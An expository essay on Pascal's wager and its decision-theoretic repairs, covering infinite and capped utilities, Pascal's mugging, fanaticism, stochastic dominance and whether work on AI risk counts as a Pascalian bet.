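| | Zeus exists | Athena exists | Apollo exists | No god exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
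| Follow Zeus | ω | ω | −ω | 100 |
| Follow no god | −ω | ω | ω | 100 |

With the extended real numbers, both rows require subtracting ∞ from ∞, which is undefined. With surreal numbers, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.7ω + 10 for following Zeus and −0.1ω + 10 for atheism. Probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5 give 0.1ω + 50 for following Zeus and 0.3ω + 50 for atheism, so atheism is better. Chen and Rubio conclude that the wager is mathematically coherent but cannot do what Pascal wanted, because the right choice depends on how probable each god is, and therefore on the evidence.

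Probability can become irrelevant again if the rewards are infinite to different degrees. Suppose Apollo's reward is infinitely better than anything the other gods offer or threaten. Then a 0.1 chance of it outweighs a 0.5 chance of Zeus's reward, and atheism is the best choice under the first set of probabilities as well.

Bartha's theory does not force this result. He asks whether someone would give up certain salvation for a tiny chance of a better heaven, with an ordinary mortal life otherwise. A person who would refuse every such gamble unless the better heaven were certain gives it a relative utility of 1, even though they prefer it. They should then choose between the two gods by probability. Bartha thinks refusing these gambles is the most reasonable attitude, but does not claim everyone must share it.

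### Adding up an eternity

Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, uses hyperreal numbers for a different purpose, to sum infinite series. One unit of happiness in every period forever is worth ω, and two units in every period are worth 2ω. If heaven is worth kω, a chance p of it is worth pkω, which rises with p, so the wager again beats the coin toss. If the happiness starts one period late, its value falls from ω to ω − 1, whereas on the extended real numbers even a million years' delay would not change the value.

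The method also distinguishes infinities that are usually treated as equal. The St Petersburg gamble pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, so its expected value is infinite even though every prize is finite. Ord values it at roughly the base-2 logarithm of ω. This is infinite but smaller than any positive real fraction of ω, so a one-in-a-billion chance of an eternity worth ω is better than the gamble. Such comparisons violate the ordinary continuity axiom, which Ord thinks we can either drop or restate with infinitesimal probabilities.

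Some of the values depend on a technical choice in how we construct the hyperreals. The series 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, for example, can come to ω/2 + 1/2 or to −ω/2. Ord also acknowledges that he has no principled reason for using ω as the unit instead of some other infinite number. In discussing the wager, McClennen asked why someone should rank gambles by their expected utility. Ord begins with amounts of value, and being able to add up the happiness in heaven does not answer McClennen's question.

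### What Pascal gains from a repair

Bartha's theorem answers McClennen's objection for people whose preferences obey the four axioms Bartha keeps. They can prefer any chance of salvation to any earthly good, prefer larger chances of salvation to smaller ones, and justify their choices by a form of expected utility. So the objection does not show that Pascalian preferences are incoherent.

Like the lexical wager, though, the repaired argument has, in Bartha's words, "no grip whatsoever" on people who lack those preferences. On his definition, salvation has infinite relative utility only for someone who already prefers any chance of it to any earthly good. He adds that this attitude would be hard to adopt and might look fanatical. He thinks Pascal's task is to make sense of his own preferences, not to persuade everyone else to wager.

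Someone might exchange a life of pleasure for a 1-in-1,000 chance of heaven but not for a 1-in-1,000,000 chance, and find the two options equally good when the chance is 1 in 10,000. Bartha's axioms don't rule out these preferences as irrational. For this person, salvation has a utility of 10,000 relative to a life of pleasure, so whether they should wager depends on how likely they think it is that God exists.

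## Does the objection matter when payoffs are finite but enormous?

Jordan accepts the objection and advises Pascalians to give salvation an enormous but finite utility. The expected utility theorem then covers the wager, but the probability of God's existence matters again. Suppose, as before, that a life of piety is worth 10 and a life of pleasure is worth 100. If salvation is worth U, wagering for God is better when

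pU + (1 − p) × 10 > 100, or p > 90/(U − 10)

Jordan thinks agnostics who consider God's existence as likely as not would still have a reason to wager, because half of an enormous number is also enormous. He divides atheists who give God's existence a nonzero probability below one half into thirds by confidence, and thinks the wager could persuade the least confident third and some of the middle third, but not the most confident third.

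He probably concedes too much. If the thirds divide the range of probabilities equally, the most confident atheists are those who give God's existence a probability below 1/6. With the figures above, the wager fails for all of them only if salvation is worth 550 or less, or at most five and a half lives of pleasure. If salvation is worth 10¹², the threshold probability falls to about 9 in 100 billion, and the wager again works for nearly every atheist.

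A finite prize also weakens the objection that many possible gods might offer rewards, because the more probable god is the better bet when the rewards are finite and equal.

A single finite prize, however large, does not conflict with the axioms, so McClennen's objection does not apply. If salvation is worth 10¹², a 90% chance of it is still better than a 10% chance, and a 10⁻¹² chance is exactly as good as a modest good worth 1. But a Pascalian who assigns salvation that value must give up the modest good for any chance of salvation greater than one in a trillion. If they would refuse, they value salvation at less than 10¹².

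### Pascal's mugging

If a larger utility can always make up for a smaller probability, anyone can use Pascal's method. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described a stranger who threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he is given five dollars. In this arrow notation for very large numbers, 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

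*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) raises a concern about an AI that judges a hypothesis's probability by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it. A short program can specify a gigantic number, so the number of lives at stake can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Such an AI might let a stranger's threat to those lives outweigh everything else it cares about.

In *Pascal's mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom turns the problem into a dialogue between Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger offers to repay Pascal by magic if he hands over his wallet. Pascal values the money in it at one happy day, and thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger can and will keep any promise he makes. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, so Pascal's expected gain is 100 days in exchange for one. Pascal says he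 has begun to doubt the mathematics of infinity, but the mugger assures him that the offer is strictly finite, and Pascal hands over his wallet.

A limit on utility would have protected him. Suppose that a wallet is worth 1, that the promised reward would be worth 10³⁰ if utility had no limit, and that the chance of receiving it is 10⁻²⁰:

Without a limit: 10⁻²⁰ × 10³⁰ = 10¹⁰

With utility capped at 10¹²: 10⁻²⁰ × 10¹² = 10⁻⁸

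In the first case Pascal should pay, and in the second he should keep his wallet.

Another reply is that bigger promises are less believable. If the chance that the mugger will deliver N happy days is 1/N², the expected gain is N × 1/N² = 1/N, so a larger offer is worth less. But this reply works only if the probability keeps falling at least as fast as the promise grows. To resist Yudkowsky's stranger this way, you would need to give his threat a probability of roughly one in 3↑↑↑↑3. You would then still disbelieve him after watching him perform miracles for the rest of your life.

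One might also say that paying is as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent them. Yudkowsky answers that the two probabilities would have to cancel exactly. If they differ at all, the difference multiplied by the number of lives still determines whether to pay.

### When utility has no upper limit

The mugger relies on always having a better prize to offer. Utility is then unbounded, meaning that every outcome has a finite value but the values have no upper limit. Each prize on such a scale satisfies continuity, but problems arise with gambles that have infinitely many possible prizes. An example is the St Petersburg gamble, where the prize doubles each time a coin lands tails and the game ends at the first head.

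Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, imagine a woman called Lin who values every dollar equally. If the game stops after n tosses and pays nothing when no head has appeared, its expected value is

(1/2) × 2 + (1/4) × 4 + … + (1/2ⁿ) × 2ⁿ = n

The full gamble is better than every shortened version, so Lin prefers it to any finite sum of money. But the gamble always pays a finite sum, so she prefers it to every prize she could win from it.

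These preferences can cost Lin money. She has one ticket, and someone offers her $100 plus a ticket to a separate game in exchange for it. She pays $50 for a ride to make the swap. Before she makes it, she learns that the other ticket has won $16. She values her own ticket, whose result she does not yet know, at more than $116, so she refuses the swap and goes home $50 poorer. She would have refused whatever the other ticket had won.

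Lin's preferences satisfy the ordinary independence axiom but violate an extension of it called Countable Independence. Under this principle, replacing the prizes in a gamble with better ones makes the gamble better, even if there are infinitely many prizes. Suppose we replace every prize in the St Petersburg gamble with a fresh St Petersburg ticket. Lin prefers the ticket to each prize, so the new gamble should be better than the old one. But the new gamble gives her a St Petersburg ticket whatever happens, so it is equivalent to the old one and cannot be better.

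Capping utility solves the problem, but Russell and Isaacs show that it is not the only solution. Their principle, Countable Independence, rules out endless sequences in which each option is at least twice as good as the one before. It does not rule out a lexical preference, so someone can rank any chance of salvation above a limited range of earthly goods and still satisfy it. Lin cannot satisfy it, even though all her prizes are finite. A Pascalian who replaces a lexical preference with unbounded finite utilities may therefore restore continuity but violate Countable Independence.

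This objection is weaker than McClennen's because it depends on which axioms we choose. The classical theorem needs only gambles with finitely many prizes and allows unbounded utility, but the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms imply that utility is bounded. *Utility need not be bounded*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats this as a flaw in the axioms and proposes a revised set that permits unbounded utility by restricting which infinite gambles the theory covers. According to the discussion below the post, another standard system, the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms, allows unbounded but not infinite utilities. One commenter objects that excluding the awkward gambles makes the problem easier but doesn't solve it, since people can think such gambles possible and have preferences about them.

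Russell and Isaacs are unsure themselves. They consider a long-lived man, Methuselah, who would give up a dollar for any chance, however small, of a longer life, if that life were long enough. His preferences seem reasonable, yet they lead to the same trouble as Lin's.

### Fanaticism and its alternatives

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that a similar problem arises even without calculating expected utilities. In their example, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 0.999, then one that gives you 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and lowers your chance of getting it by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, you have a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that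 it works is less than 1 in 10²¹.

If every trade is an improvement, and improvements add up, the last ticket is better than the first. This leads to fanaticism, the view that even a tiny chance can outweigh any sure good if the payoff is large enough. Beckstead and Thomas call it recklessness. Avoiding it requires either refusing some trade, however much larger the next reward, or denying that a series of improvements leaves you better off. Denying this means giving up transitivity, which exposes you to the same kind of exploitation as circular preferences.

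A cap on utility gives you a reason to stop trading, but it has odd effects elsewhere. Suppose that 10¹⁰ years of happy life brings you very close to the cap. You can choose between two bets on a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | 10¹⁰ happy years | 1 hour of misery |
| Second bet | 10⁸⁰ happy years | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

The extra years add almost nothing to your utility, so if the cap is tight enough, you should choose the first bet to avoid one second of misery.

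In ethics, a cap can also make present choices depend on distant events. If the total value of the world cannot exceed 100, and happy lives in remote galaxies already contribute 99.999, then ending extreme poverty on Earth can add at most 0.001. This objection matters for anyone deciding how to help others, but not for the gambler in Pascal's wager, who cares only about his own happiness.

Ignoring very small probabilities creates a different problem. In the version that Beckstead and Thomas examine, saving one life with a probability just above the cut-off can be better than saving 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it, even if the two probabilities are almost equal.

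Wilkinson (2020) argues in *In defense of fanaticism* that consequences like these are worse than accepting fanaticism. He imagines a donor who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. He admits that choosing the research seems wrong when its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, but doubts we should trust this reaction. In one experiment he cites, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. This is a good reason to distrust our intuitions about small probabilities, though it doesn't show that fanaticism is right.

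Fanaticism also leads back to Pascal's original wager. Suppose you would give up any sure finite good for any nonzero chance, however small, of some larger finite reward. An infinite reward is better than that finite one, so you should also give up the sure good for the same chance of an infinite reward. Beckstead and Thomas call this "infinity obsession" and note that it violates continuity. A Pascalian who replaces the infinite prize with unbounded finite ones therefore faces McClennen's objection again once they admit that an infinitely good outcome is possible. A cap on utility avoids this because eternal life can then be better than any finite life and still have finite utility.

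Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes a rule that does not use expected utilities. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of payoff, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely. Tarsney's rule forbids only dominated options. A 90% chance of heaven dominates a 10% chance, even if heaven is infinitely good. But neither paying the mugger nor refusing dominates the other, because paying gives you a better chance of an enormous reward and refusing gives you a better chance of ending the day with at least what you had, so the rule permits either.

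Taken alone, the rule is too permissive, since it lets us choose a 51% chance of saving 10 lives over a 50% chance of saving 1,000. Tarsney replies that we are also uncertain how much value the world contains apart from our choice. When we add this uncertainty to both options, the one with the higher expected value often becomes dominant. This happens much less easily when its advantage comes from a tiny chance of an extreme payoff, so the rule can require us to take ordinary good bets without requiring us to pay the mugger.

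### Is reducing AI risk a Pascalian bet?

People sometimes dismiss work on AI risk as a Pascal's wager or a Pascal's mugging, because it seems to offer a small chance of preventing an enormous loss. Whether the comparison is fair depends on three quantities: the probability c that AI causes a catastrophe if you do nothing, the probability r that your action would prevent a catastrophe that was otherwise going to happen, and the value V at stake. If V is a number of lives, then:

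Expected lives saved = c × r × V

Suppose the catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening (c), and your action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing it if it would otherwise happen (r). Your action then lowers the risk by one in a million. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, the action saves 8,000 lives in expectation. The result would be the same if c were 0.1% and r were 1 in 1,000. A catastrophe can therefore be fairly likely even when one person has little chance of preventing it, and its likelihood alone does not make every attempt to prevent it a good bet.

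The entry *Pascal's mugging* on the Effective Altruism Forum criticizes people for misapplying the term to high-stakes cases regardless of probability. It compares work on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or future, with voting. One vote is very unlikely to decide an election, but it may be worth casting because the result affects so many people. Jordan similarly defends his finite wager by comparing it to an argument for acting on global warming before the evidence is conclusive. He sees nothing wrong with that argument's structure, though people may dispute its probabilities.

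Some arguments for reducing existential risk count future people as well. Tarsney quotes one from Bostrom, who estimated that civilization might eventually support 10⁵² lives. Bostrom argued that even if that figure has only a 1% chance of being right, a minuscule reduction in risk is worth far more than a billion lives. The next table gives the expected number of lives saved for stakes of different sizes, taking each stake as certain.

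| Reduction in risk (c × r) | 8 billion present lives | 10⁵² future lives | Infinitely many future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 8,000 | 10⁴⁶ | ∞ |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.008 | 10⁴⁰ | ∞ |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 8 × 10⁻²¹ | 10²² | ∞ |

McClennen was writing about Pascal, so applying the objection to AI risk is an inference. The objection seems to apply only when the stake is infinite. In that case, the calculation cannot show that reducing AI risk deserves priority, because any action with some chance of securing an infinite future, such as tracking asteroids, has the same expected value. When only present lives are at stake, the payoff is finite and the probability matters. Showing that a project reduces the risk by 10⁻¹² rather than 10⁻⁶ would then refute the expected-value case for it.

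The argument from 10⁵² lives does not conflict with the classical axioms, but it resembles the mugging. The probability still affects the total, but almost any positive probability makes the total large enough to outweigh present needs. Balfour illustrates this worry in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), where a stranger in a pub asks Pascal's descendant for a pint. This mugger relies on the tiny chance that an everyday action affects humanity's long-term future, rather than on magic powers.

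A cap on utility separates these cases. Suppose no outcome can be worth more than 10¹² lives, and value rises in proportion to lives up to that limit. A one-in-a-million reduction in risk is then worth up to a million lives if we count future people, and 8,000 if we count only people alive now. A reduction of 10⁻³⁰ is worth at most 10⁻¹⁸ of a life. Someone who accepts the cap can therefore support AI safety work that has a realistic chance of helping and still refuse to buy the stranger a drink.

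If 10,000 people each lower the risk by one in a million, and their efforts add up, together they lower it by 1%. But if all 8 billion people alive each lowered it by 10⁻³⁰, the total reduction would be less than one in 10²⁰. With effects that small, it is also hard to know whether an action lowers the risk or raises it. A safety project might prevent an accident, or it might make a dangerous system easier to sell. If the action raises the risk, multiplying by 10⁵² magnifies the harm as much as it would have magnified the benefit.
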